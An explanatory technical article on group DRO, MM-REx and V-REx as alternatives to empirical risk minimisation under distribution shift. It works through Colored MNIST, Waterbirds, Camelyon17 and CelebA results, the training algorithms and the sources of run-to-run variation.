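# V-REx, group DRO and related domain-based training objectives: how they work, when they beat empirical risk minimisation, and why their results vary between runs

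## What problem are domain-based training objectives meant to solve?

Domain-based training objectives train a machine-learning model using information about where each example came from, such as which hospital or country. Researchers developed them to address a specific failure, usually illustrated by a model that classifies cows by the grass behind them. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows how a commercial image-tagging service labelled photographs of cows. For cows on an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one seaside photograph, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore but no animal, and for another, the closest label was "mammal".

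*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses a thought experiment to suggest a likely cause of the failure on those photographs. Suppose most pictures of cows come from green pastures and most pictures of camels from deserts. A model that labels green landscapes "cow" and beige landscapes "camel" then gets most of its training pictures right, so its training error doesn't reveal the problem. Now suppose the pictures come from two countries, and the cows stand on green pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% from the other. The link between cows and grass varies by country, while the shape of a cow stays the same. Recording each picture's country makes this difference visible, and domain-based objectives try to exploit it.

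### Risk, domains and ordinary training

A *domain*, which many papers call an environment, is one source of data with its own distribution. Let $P_e(X,Y)$ be the distribution of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ in domain $e$, let $f_\theta$ be a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\ell$ be the loss, a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. The *risk* of the model on domain $e$ is its expected loss there:

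$$R_e(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\right]$$

Ordinary training makes no use of $e$. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) pools the $n$ training examples from all domains and looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{e}\frac{n_e}{n}\,\hat R_e(\theta)$$

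In the second form, $n_e$ is the number of examples from domain $e$ and $\hat R_e$ is the average loss over them. Each domain counts in proportion to its size, so a model can do very badly on a domain with 1% of the data with little effect on the total. With two domains of equal size, risks of 0.1 and 0.5 give the same total as two risks of 0.3.

None of this matters much if the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, as ERM normally assumes. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that researchers often make this assumption true by shuffling their data. For example, the original NIST handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. This shuffling also discarded information about what stays stable from one writer to the next.

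Under ERM, a large neural network can reach nearly the same average loss with many different parameter values, and the values that training arrives at depend on random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data. A number called the *seed* fixes those choices, and the spread of results across seeds is the *run-to-run variation*. Papers differ in how much they redraw between repetitions. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, a large comparison of training methods, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) drew new initial weights, data splits and hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that training does not itself adjust), so their error bars include variation from all three.

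### Spurious and invariant features

A *spurious feature* predicts the label in training, but its link to the label changes elsewhere. A *spurious shift* is such a change between training and test. An *invariant feature* has the same link to the label in every domain under consideration.

A small example from Arjovsky and colleagues makes the difference exact. The label $Y$ is a number, $X_1$ is a cause of it and $X_2$ is an effect of it:

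$$X_1 \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y = X_1 + \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2 = Y + \mathcal N(0,1)$$

The two training domains have $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$. A least-squares fit of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. A fit on both inputs gives $X_1$ the weight $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ the weight $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, so the weight on $X_2$ is about 0.91 in the first domain and 0.95 in the second. ERM on the pooled data therefore puts almost all the weight on $X_2$. This works well within the training domains, because $X_2$ is the label plus a little noise. But if something else sets $X_2$ in a new domain, say to a million, the fitted model's predictions are far off, while the rule $\hat Y = X_1$ is as accurate as before.

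The squared error of the rule $\hat Y = X_1$ is $\sigma^2$, which is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. A feature can therefore keep the same link to the label while the risk of using it changes between domains. Any method that compares risks between domains must account for this.

Definitions also differ in how much must stay the same across domains. Arjovsky and colleagues require the expected label, given the feature, to match. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, require the whole distribution of the label, given the feature, to match. In the example, $X_1$ fails this stricter requirement because the noise differs between domains. The two definitions are equivalent for yes-or-no labels, because the probability of a "yes" determines both the expected label and the whole distribution.

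Both definitions are relative to a set of domains. Suppose that in every country that supplied training pictures, cows stood on grass 90% of the time and camels did so at the same low rate. Grass would then count as an invariant feature across the training data, and the country labels would provide no evidence against relying on it, even if the model later did badly on pictures taken on a beach.

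### Groups, and what the two objectives do with them

A *group* is a subset of the data defined in advance, often by the label together with an attribute. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) defines one group for each combination of label and attribute, so images of cows and camels on grass or sand make four groups. The paper assumes that each example's group is known in training but not at test time, so the model cannot take the group as an input.

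Within a group such as "cows on sand", animal and background are both fixed, so neither can predict the other. The correlation between them comes entirely from the relative sizes of the groups. A country contains both animals and both backgrounds, so it has a correlation of its own. Much of the literature nevertheless applies the same formulas to these groups as to domains such as countries or hospitals.

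Group distributionally robust optimisation (*group DRO*), as Sagawa and colleagues adapted it for neural networks, uses the labels to compute a separate risk for each group and minimises the largest. Variance risk extrapolation (*V-REx*), introduced by Krueger and colleagues, uses the labels to add a penalty on the variance of the risks across the training domains.

### Two test situations

The phrase "robust to distribution shift" can refer to two different tests. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, separates them formally. It treats the training data as a mixture of domains, $P^{\text{train}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{train}}P_d$, and the test data as another mixture with weights $q_d^{\text{test}}$.

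In *subpopulation shift*, every domain in the test data also occurred in training, and only the proportions change. For example, the training data might contain few cows on sand and the test data many. The usual measure is *worst-group accuracy*, the test accuracy on the group where the model does worst. In *domain generalisation*, the test domains and the training domains do not overlap. For example, a model might be trained on data from some hospitals and tested on data from another. The usual measure is average accuracy on the new domain, one form of *out-of-distribution accuracy*. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz add that the method has no access to data from the test domain, not even unlabelled data, which distinguishes domain generalisation from unsupervised domain adaptation.

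The risk on a mixture of groups is the weighted average of the risks on each group. So if a model's true risk is at most 0.2 on every group, its risk is at most 0.2 for any proportions of those groups, without further assumptions. Low loss on a small group's training examples does not guarantee low true risk on that group, since the model may have memorised them. The averaging argument does not cover an unseen hospital, where one has to assume that whatever stayed constant across the training hospitals will stay constant in the new one. The training data cannot confirm this assumption.

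The two problems are easy to confuse because their vocabulary overlaps. Koh and colleagues use "domain" for both, and some of their datasets combine the two. In one, the training and test satellite images come from the same world regions, but the test images are from later years. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) study only worst-group accuracy and treat domain generalisation as a separate problem. They illustrate the first with a dataset in which most dogs wear collars and most cats do not, and the second with training on photographs and testing on cartoons.

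### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST so that the spurious feature is a better guide in training than the invariant one. They start from images of handwritten digits and give each a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They flip that label with probability 0.25 to get the final label. They then choose a colour, red for 1 and green for 0, that agrees with the final label except when a second random flip reverses it. The probability of this second flip is 0.2 in the first training domain, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test domain. The accuracy of a model that uses only one of the two features follows directly:

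| Feature used | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |

Even a model that recognises every digit's shape perfectly gets only 75% accuracy, because the first flip is random noise. Colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time over two training domains of equal size. When colour and shape disagree, colour is more likely to be right, so adding shape would not change the best guess for any image. Minimising average training error therefore favours a model that relies on colour, and that model fails at test time.

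In any mixture of the two training domains, colour agrees with the label between 80% and 90% of the time. In the test domain it agrees only 10% of the time, far outside that range, so the task is domain generalisation. Sorting the training images by label and colour instead gives four groups. Images within each group look alike in all three domains, so the test domain is a mixture of the same four groups in different proportions. Whether a dataset poses domain generalisation or a shift in group proportions therefore depends partly on whether the training method receives domain labels or group labels.

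Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use a variant that holds out each of the three domains in turn. Only one of these three tests is the original problem, so an average over all three is not comparable with a result on the original problem alone.

### Waterbirds

Waterbirds is the standard dataset for known groups. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of the photographs in an existing collection, CUB, and pasted them onto new backgrounds: ocean or lake for water, bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set 95% of each class appears on the matching background. *ExMap* (2024), a later paper on the same problem, lists the sizes of the four groups, which add up to 4,795 images:

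| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The 56 waterbirds on land make up just over 1% of the training data. The validation and test sets split each class evenly between land and water backgrounds, so they test performance under subpopulation shift. *Just Train Twice* (Liu et al., 2021) kept the same splits, which makes its results easier to compare with the original ones.

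Practitioners would rarely have a balanced validation set like this one. Sagawa and colleagues expect that tuning for worst-group accuracy would be harder and noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training set. They also weight the test groups by their shares of the training set when computing average accuracy, so the two rare groups barely affect that average.

The bird labels may contain errors too. Sagawa and colleagues define waterbirds using a list of seabirds and waterfowl that includes the tern. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) uses the same division into water and land, and its species list marks the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as water. All three are landbirds whose names contain the letters "tern", so an automatic text search is a plausible cause. If the standard dataset has the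 same mistake, some of its "waterbirds on land" are actually landbirds on land, and even a few such images matter in a group of 56.

### Camelyon17

Koh and colleagues' version of Camelyon17 consists of 96-by-96-pixel patches from microscope slides of breast cancer patients' lymph nodes. The label records whether the central 32-by-32 region contains any tumour tissue, according to pathologists' outlines. The domains are five hospitals in the Netherlands, with ten slides each. Three hospitals supply the 302,436 training patches, a fourth supplies 34,904 for validation, and a fifth supplies 85,054 for testing. A second validation set of 33,560 patches comes from the training hospitals' slides. Koh and colleagues chose the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive, so the dataset is a deliberately hard test of domain generalisation. The patch counts also overstate the dataset's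 effective size, since all the test patches come from ten slides.

Earlier work cited by Koh and colleagues suggests that the hospitals differ mainly in how they stain their slides. Half the patches from each hospital contain tumour, so recognising the hospital alone doesn't help a model predict tumour. However, some shade or texture might indicate tumour under the three training hospitals' stains and something else under the fifth's. That would be a spurious shift, but nobody designed it, so we can't tell how strong it is from how the dataset was built, the way we can with the colours in Colored MNIST or the backgrounds in Waterbirds.

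## How does group DRO work?

Group DRO belongs to a family of methods called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). These methods start from a set $\mathcal Q$ of distributions that might occur at test time, the *uncertainty set*, and minimise the expected loss under the worst of them:

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\right]$$

If the real test distribution belongs to $\mathcal Q$, the test risk can't exceed this worst case. Choosing $\mathcal Q$ is difficult. Including every distribution within some distance of the training distribution amounts to allowing any reweighting of individual training examples up to a limit. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that this achieves almost nothing in classification. Each prediction is either right or wrong,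 so the worst reweighting shifts weight onto the wrong ones. The worst-case error then depends only on the share of predictions that are wrong, which is the ordinary error rate. Ranking models by worst-case error therefore gives the same order as ranking them by ordinary error, as long as the worst-case error stays below 100%.

Their remedy was to let the opponent change only the proportions of groups chosen by the user, while the distribution within each group stays fixed. On the Adult income dataset, with the two classes as groups, ERM and the unrestricted method both had an error of 30.4% under the worst permitted change in proportions, compared with 19.1% for the restricted method. The restricted method's ordinary error was 18.7%, higher than ERM's 15.3%.

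### Why the worst mixture is a single group

Group DRO removes the limit on how far the proportions may move. With $m$ groups and distributions $P_1,\dots,P_m$, the uncertainty set contains every mixture of them:

$$\mathcal Q=\Big\{\sum_{g=1}^m q_gP_g\ :\ q_g\ge 0,\ \sum_{g=1}^m q_g=1\Big\}$$

The risk under a mixture is the weighted average $\sum_g q_gR_g(\theta)$, which reaches its maximum, the largest group risk, when all the weight is on the worst group. So

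$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\max_{g}R_g(\theta),\qquad \hat\theta_{\text{DRO}}=\arg\min_\theta\max_g\hat R_g(\theta)$$

where $\hat R_g$ is the average loss on the training examples from group $g$. With group risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, for instance, an equal mixture has a risk of 0.3, and moving weight to the third group raises it until it reaches 0.6. If several groups tie for the worst, mixtures of them are equally bad but no worse.

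The group DRO objective does not weight groups by size. In Waterbirds, it treats the average loss on 56 waterbirds on land the same way as the average loss on 3,498 landbirds on land.

The worst mixture is a single group only because nothing limits how much weight one group can receive. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, used topics as groups and capped each topic's share of the test text at its training share divided by a constant $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.2$, a topic that makes up 10% of the training text can make up at most half of the test text, so the worst mixture must include other topics.

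Oren and colleagues also found a problem with minimising the worst group's risk. A group can have a high risk because the model handles it badly or because no model could predict it well. With the usual log loss, their training concentrated almost entirely on difficult topics such as long news stories. They corrected this by subtracting an estimate of each topic's difficulty from its loss. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, addressed the same problem by minimising the average of the $k$ largest group risks, so that one outlying group cannot dominate. Standard group DRO uses neither the difficulty adjustment nor the averaging.

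### The training algorithm

The maximum over groups is awkward to optimise directly, because finding the worst group exactly would require a pass over all the data at every step. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a running weight $q_g$ for each group and update the weights and the model together. Each step $t$ goes as follows:

1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with equal probability for every group, and draw one training example $(x,y)$ from it.
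2. Compute the model's loss on the example and multiply the group's weight by the exponential of that loss: $q_g\leftarrow q_g\exp(\eta_q\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y))$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
4. Take a gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's new weight: $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla_\theta\ell(f_\theta(x),y)$, where $\eta_\theta$ is the learning rate.

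Suppose four groups start with weights of 0.25, the step size $\eta_q$ is 0.1, and the drawn example has a loss of 2. The weight of that example's group becomes $0.25\times e^{0.2}\approx0.305$. Dividing all four weights by their sum then gives 0.289 for that group and 0.237 for each of the others.

Repeating these updates makes each weight proportional to $\exp(\eta_q L_g)$, where $L_g$ is the sum of all the losses so far on examples from group $g$. With $\eta_q=0.01$, a gap of 0.5 between the losses of two groups, sustained over 1,000 draws from each, multiplies the ratio of their weights by $e^5$, or about 148. A group whose loss falls to the level of the others keeps the weight it has gained, and loses it only when its loss falls below theirs. Each update depends on a few random examples, so the weights are also noisy, which is one reason runs with different seeds can give different results.

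Drawing groups with equal probability balances the training data, even if the group weights never move from their starting values (0.25 each in Waterbirds). In that dataset, each image of a waterbird on land is drawn about 62 times as often as each image of a landbird on land.

In practice, people train on batches. The implementation in *experiments.algorithms.groupDRO* computes each group's average loss in a batch, updates all the group weights at once and then minimises the weighted sum of the group losses. It stops with an error if the settings don't specify equal sampling of groups. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO took less than 5% longer to run than ordinary gradient descent, because computing the loss and its gradient takes most of the time in both.

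The earlier algorithm of Oren and colleagues changed the weights abruptly, giving the topics with the highest average loss so far as much weight as the cap allowed. Sagawa and colleagues replaced this with gradual updates after seeing instability in some settings. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, found no such instability with their own version of the abrupt algorithm, which calculates the worst-case loss slightly differently. Their version performed about as well as the gradual algorithm.

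For convex losses, the gradual algorithm has a guarantee. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the amount by which the worst-group risk of the parameters, averaged over $T$ steps, exceeds the lowest achievable worst-group risk. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T]\le 2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\log m)}{T}}$$

where $B_\Theta$, $B_\nabla$ and $B_\ell$ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradients and the loss. Halving the bound takes four times as many steps, and so does doubling the number of groups, plus a little for the logarithm. Zhang and colleagues traced the steep cost of extra groups to the equal sampling in step 1, which makes the gradient estimates noisy. Their own algorithms need fewer examples by a factor of about $m$. One draws an example from every group at each step, and another draws a single example but chooses its group adaptively. Neither guarantee covers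 neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

If the loss is convex, the group DRO solution also minimises an ordinary weighted loss for some fixed set of group weights, though finding those weights means solving the group DRO problem. This can fail when the loss is non-convex. Sagawa and colleagues constructed an example with two data points where the best worst-case loss is 0.6, but minimising any fixed weighting of the two losses gives a worst-case loss of 1.0.

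### Why the choice of groups matters

Nothing in the algorithm identifies spurious features. It only compares average losses between the groups that the user supplies, so a spurious feature has to produce a high loss in at least one of them. Colored MNIST shows how much depends on this. The error rates below follow from the way the dataset was built:

| Model | Highest error over the two training domains | Highest error over the four label-and-colour groups |
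|---|---|---|
| Uses colour only | 20% | 100% |
| Uses digit shape only | 25% | 25% |

When the groups are the two domains, the colour model has the lower worst-case error, so group DRO favours it. Grouping by both label and colour instead gives four groups, two of which contain only images whose colour indicates the wrong label. The colour model misclassifies all of these images, so the shape model has a much lower worst-case error.

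Experimental results are consistent with the arithmetic for domains. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) trained models on two Colored MNIST domains and estimated their worst-case risk when the relationship between colour and label changes. The estimated risk was about 0.95 for ERM and 0.90 for group DRO, compared with 0.25 for a classifier trained on grey-scale images.

In the least-squares example of Arjovsky and colleagues, group DRO over domains also relies on the spurious input $X_2$, slightly more than ERM does. Every linear rule has at least as much squared error in the noisier of the two domains as in the other, so group DRO amounts to fitting the noisier domain alone, which puts a weight of 20/21, or 0.952, on $X_2$. ERM on equal amounts of data from both domains puts 15/16, or 0.938, on it. Using whole hospitals as groups carries the same risk. On Camelyon17,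 Koh and colleagues used group DRO to minimise the loss on the worst training hospital, and relying on a texture that predicts tumour in all three training hospitals also lowers that loss.

Zhou and colleagues worked out how badly chosen groups can block the method. Suppose a feature $S$ and a label $Y$ are each 0 or 1, and are unrelated in the population the model should serve. In the first training group, $Y$ is always 1 when $S=1$ and is a coin toss when $S=0$. In the second, $Y$ is always 0 when $S=0$ and is a coin toss when $S=1$. If both values of $S$ are equally common in each group, a mixture with weight $q$ on the first group gives

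$$P(Y=1\mid S=1)-P(Y=1\mid S=0)=\frac{1+q}{2}-\frac{q}{2}=\frac12$$

The link between $S$ and $Y$ is equally strong for every $q$, so no reweighting of the groups can remove it.

They then constructed similarly misleading groups from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to tell blond from dark hair and the spurious attribute is gender. In one of the two groups every man had dark hair, and in the other every woman did. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 42.9% with these groups, close to ERM's 40.1%, and 86.1% with the usual four groups of hair colour and gender. Zhou and colleagues designed the two groups to cause problems, but group DRO also gained little over ERM with a more natural division. On tweets labelled for toxic language, it reached 35.2% when the groups were based on dialect alone, against 34.3% for ERM, and 56.0% when they combined dialect and label.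 All figures are averages over five seeds, with standard deviations of about one to two points.

Splitting the data into more groups does not always help. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) points out that if an attribute has very many possible values, each group contains at most one example, and group DRO then encourages the model to memorise the training data. Moderately imprecise groups do less harm. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment with "wearing lipstick" in place of gender and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the exact groups and 37.8% for ERM.

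*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that group DRO needs group labels for every training and validation example, and that these labels are often unavailable in practice.

### Regularisation and the founding experiments

Well-chosen groups were not enough for group DRO to work well with large neural networks. Sagawa and colleagues tested it on three datasets, Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. CelebA has 162,770 training images, and its smallest group is the 1,387 images of blond men. MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are much more common in the contradictory pairs, so the six groups combine the three labels with the presence or absence of such a word.

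They started from pretrained networks, ResNet50 for images and BERT for text, and trained each under different amounts of *regularisation*, meaning anything that limits how closely a model fits its training data. The standard setting let the models train until they fitted the data almost perfectly. The second setting used a strong $L_2$ penalty, which adds $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss and so keeps the parameters small. The usual $\lambda$ for ResNet50 is 0.0001, and they raised it to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The third setting was early stopping, after one pass over the data for the image models and three for BERT. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent:

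| Setting | Dataset | ERM, training | Group DRO, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9 | 100.0 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 99.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong $L_2$ | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 97.5 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Strong $L_2$ | CelebA | 40.4 | 93.4 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 74.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
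| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 | 85.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 83.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

In the standard setting, both methods classify nearly every training example correctly, even in the smallest group. Once the loss is close to zero in every group, the average loss and the largest group loss are both near their minimum, so a model that is optimal for ERM is also optimal for group DRO. The exponentials in step 2 are then close to 1, so the weights barely change, and the gradients in step 4 almost vanish. The models still fail on the rare groups at test time because they have memorised those groups' training examples.

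Regularisation makes a perfect fit impossible, so some examples must keep a substantial loss, and which ones now depends on the objective. ERM minimises the average loss, in which a group with 1% of the data has little weight, so that group can be left with a high loss. ERM's worst-group training accuracy on Waterbirds drops to 35.7% under the strong penalty, while group DRO's stays at 97.5%. The penalty also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy within each group, so most of group DRO's advantage in training carries over to the test set.

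Average test accuracy changed much less. Under the strong penalty, it was 96.6% for group DRO and 95.7% for ERM on Waterbirds, and 93.5% for group DRO and 95.8% for ERM on CelebA. With early stopping, group DRO's average was lower than ERM's by 0.6 points on Waterbirds, 2.8 on CelebA and 1.4 on MultiNLI.

Part of the contrast in the table comes from ERM getting worse. On Waterbirds, regularisation lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3% and then 6.7%, so comparing the methods within one setting overstates what a practitioner would gain by switching. Sagawa and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, choosing the penalty and stopping time separately for each method by worst-group validation accuracy. Group DRO then reached 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI, against 63.7%, 47.8% and 66.4% for ERM. Sampling every group with equal frequency gave 88.0%,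 83.3% and 64.8%, which is close to group DRO on the two image datasets. The standard deviations for these results, between 1.1 and 3.7 points, are binomial, so they reflect the limited number of test examples in a group but not variation between seeds.

Two results complicate the explanation. First, group DRO beat ERM by 17 points on Waterbirds in the standard setting, although both had fitted every training group perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues describe the methods as performing similarly in that setting, which is true of CelebA and MultiNLI but not of Waterbirds. Many models fit the training data perfectly, and group DRO's sampling and weights may have led training to a better one before the losses vanished. Second, the right kind of regularisation depends on the model. Sagawa and colleagues tried seven $L_2$ penalties from 0.01 to 10 for BERT on MultiNLI, and none improved worst-group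 accuracy; only early stopping did.

### Group adjustment

Even with a strong penalty, the gap between training and test performance is larger for some groups than for others. For the regularised group DRO model on Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Two groups with the same training loss can therefore have very different test losses, and the group with the highest training loss may not have the highest test loss.

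Sagawa and colleagues dealt with this by adding an estimate of the gap to each group's training loss. For a group with $n_g$ training examples, the adjusted objective is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{adj}}=\arg\min_\theta\max_g\left\{\hat R_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}$$

The square root is there because the error of an average over $n$ independent examples typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The constant $C$ represents the model's capacity to overfit, and the user tunes it on validation data. With $C=2$, the adjustment in Waterbirds is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Group DRO then treats the small group as the worse of the two until its training loss is about 0.23 lower than the large group's.

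The added term does not depend on $\theta$, so it leaves each group's gradient unchanged and affects only which group is the worst. ERM does not select a worst group, so the same term would add a constant to its loss and have no effect on training.

With the strong $L_2$ penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gaps between training and test varied less from group to group, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. On Waterbirds, $C=2$ worked best. At $C=4$ the adjustment overcompensated, and the small groups improved while the large ones got worse, so tuning $C$ requires a reliable estimate of validation accuracy in every group.

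## How does V-REx work, and why should equal risks favour invariant features?

Group DRO protects a model only against mixtures of the training domains, and the test domain of Colored MNIST lies far outside any such mixture. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* assumes that the test domain will differ from the training domains in the same ways that those domains differ from each other, but perhaps by much more. Krueger and colleagues based two training objectives on this assumption, MM-REx and V-REx.

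### MM-REx: group DRO with negative weights

Minimax risk extrapolation (*MM-REx*) looks for the largest weighted sum of the domain risks, as group DRO does. But it lets the weights fall below zero, down to a limit $\lambda_{\min}$ that the user sets:

$$R_{\text{MM-REx}}(\theta)=\max_{\substack{\sum_e\lambda_e=1\\ \lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}}}\ \sum_{e=1}^m\lambda_eR_e(\theta)$$

The sum is largest when every domain except the worst has the minimum weight. The weights must add up to 1, so the worst domain then has weight $1-(m-1)\lambda_{\min}$. If $\bar R$ is the mean of the $m$ risks, the objective becomes

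$$(1-m\lambda_{\min})\max_eR_e+\lambda_{\min}\sum_eR_e\;=\;\bar R+(1-m\lambda_{\min})\left(\max_eR_e-\bar R\right)$$

In the right-hand form, $\lambda_{\min}$ sets the weight on the gap between the worst domain's risk and the average risk. At $\lambda_{\min}=1/m$ this weight is zero and the objective is the mean risk, which is ERM for domains of equal size. At $\lambda_{\min}=0$ the objective is group DRO. Negative values give the gap more weight than group DRO does, and as $\lambda_{\min}$ goes to minus infinity, the objective stays finite only for models with equal risks in all the training domains.

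A negative weight has a concrete meaning because a risk is an average over a distribution. Doubling the risk on one domain and subtracting the risk on another gives the risk on a new "domain" whose probabilities are twice the first domain's minus the second's. In Colored MNIST, colour disagrees with the label on 20% of the images in one training domain and 10% in the other. Weights of 2 and −1 produce a domain where it disagrees on 2 × 20% − 10% = 30% of them. Weights of 8 and −7 produce the test domain, where it disagrees on 90%, so MM-REx covers the test domain once $\lambda_{\min}$ is −7 or lower.

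Some combinations don't correspond to any real data. With weights of −2 and 3, colour would disagree with the label on −10% of the images. Krueger and colleagues allow such "quasiprobability" distributions, since the weighted sum of risks is still well defined.

Negative weights also make optimisation harder, because a weighted sum of convex risks is convex when all the weights are positive but may not be when some are negative. *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Nonconvex Optimization* (2024) uses negative weights in NegDRO, a related method for finding the causes of a label without testing every subset of the inputs. The paper treats the loss of convexity as the fundamental difference between its problem and group DRO.

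### V-REx: a penalty on the variance of the risks

V-REx replaces the maximum with a penalty on the variance of the risks across domains:

$$R_{\text{V-REx}}(\theta)=\sum_{e=1}^mR_e(\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\big),\qquad \mathrm{Var}=\frac1m\sum_{e=1}^m(R_e-\bar R)^2$$

The penalty weight $\beta$ runs from 0, which gives ERM for domains of equal size, to infinity, which forces the risks to be equal. The variance is proportional to the average squared difference between pairs of risks, so the penalty depends on the differences between all the domains, not just on how each differs from the worst.

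The gradient shows what this does in training. Differentiating the variance gives

$$\nabla\mathrm{Var}=\frac2m\sum_e(R_e-\bar R)(\nabla R_e-\nabla\bar R)=\frac2m\sum_e(R_e-\bar R)\nabla R_e$$

The term in $\nabla\bar R$ drops out because the deviations from the mean add up to zero. Adding the gradient of the summed risks gives

$$\nabla R_{\text{V-REx}}=\sum_{e=1}^m\left[1+\frac{2\beta}{m}\left(R_e-\bar R\right)\right]\nabla R_e$$

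V-REx is therefore a form of reweighted training. Domains with above-average risk get a weight above 1, and those with below-average risk get a weight below 1, while the average weight stays at 1. If a domain's risk is more than $m/(2\beta)$ below the mean, its weight is negative, and the gradient step pushes its loss up. With two domains and $\beta=10{,}000$, this threshold is only 0.0001.

Group DRO cannot do this because its weights are never negative. Its weights also build up over the whole run, whereas V-REx weights depend only on the current risks. MM-REx weights do too, but they jump when a different domain becomes the worst. With two domains and $\lambda_{\min}=-1$, they switch from 2 and −1 to −1 and 2. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx simpler, more stable and more effective than MM-REx, and suggested that its smoother gradients may be why.

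V-REx can raise the loss on a domain that the model handles well. The justification is that the low loss there may come from a spurious feature that happens to work best in that domain. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, show that a large model trained by ERM can fit noisy labels by relying on the spurious feature and memorising the exceptions, and that label noise makes ERM more prone to this solution. They argue that V-REx counters this because raising the loss on easy domains works against memorisation.

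### Colour against shape

Colored MNIST gives a simple case to compute by hand. Take error rates as risks, so that a predictor using only colour has risks of 0.20 and 0.10 in the two training domains and a predictor using only shape has 0.25 in both. The four objectives then take these values:

| Objective | Colour only | Shape only | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (sum of risks) | 0.30 | 0.50 | Colour |
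| Group DRO (largest risk) | 0.20 | 0.25 | Colour |
| MM-REx, $\lambda_{\min}=-1$ | 0.30 | 0.25 | Shape |
| V-REx, $\beta=100$ | 0.55 | 0.50 | Shape |

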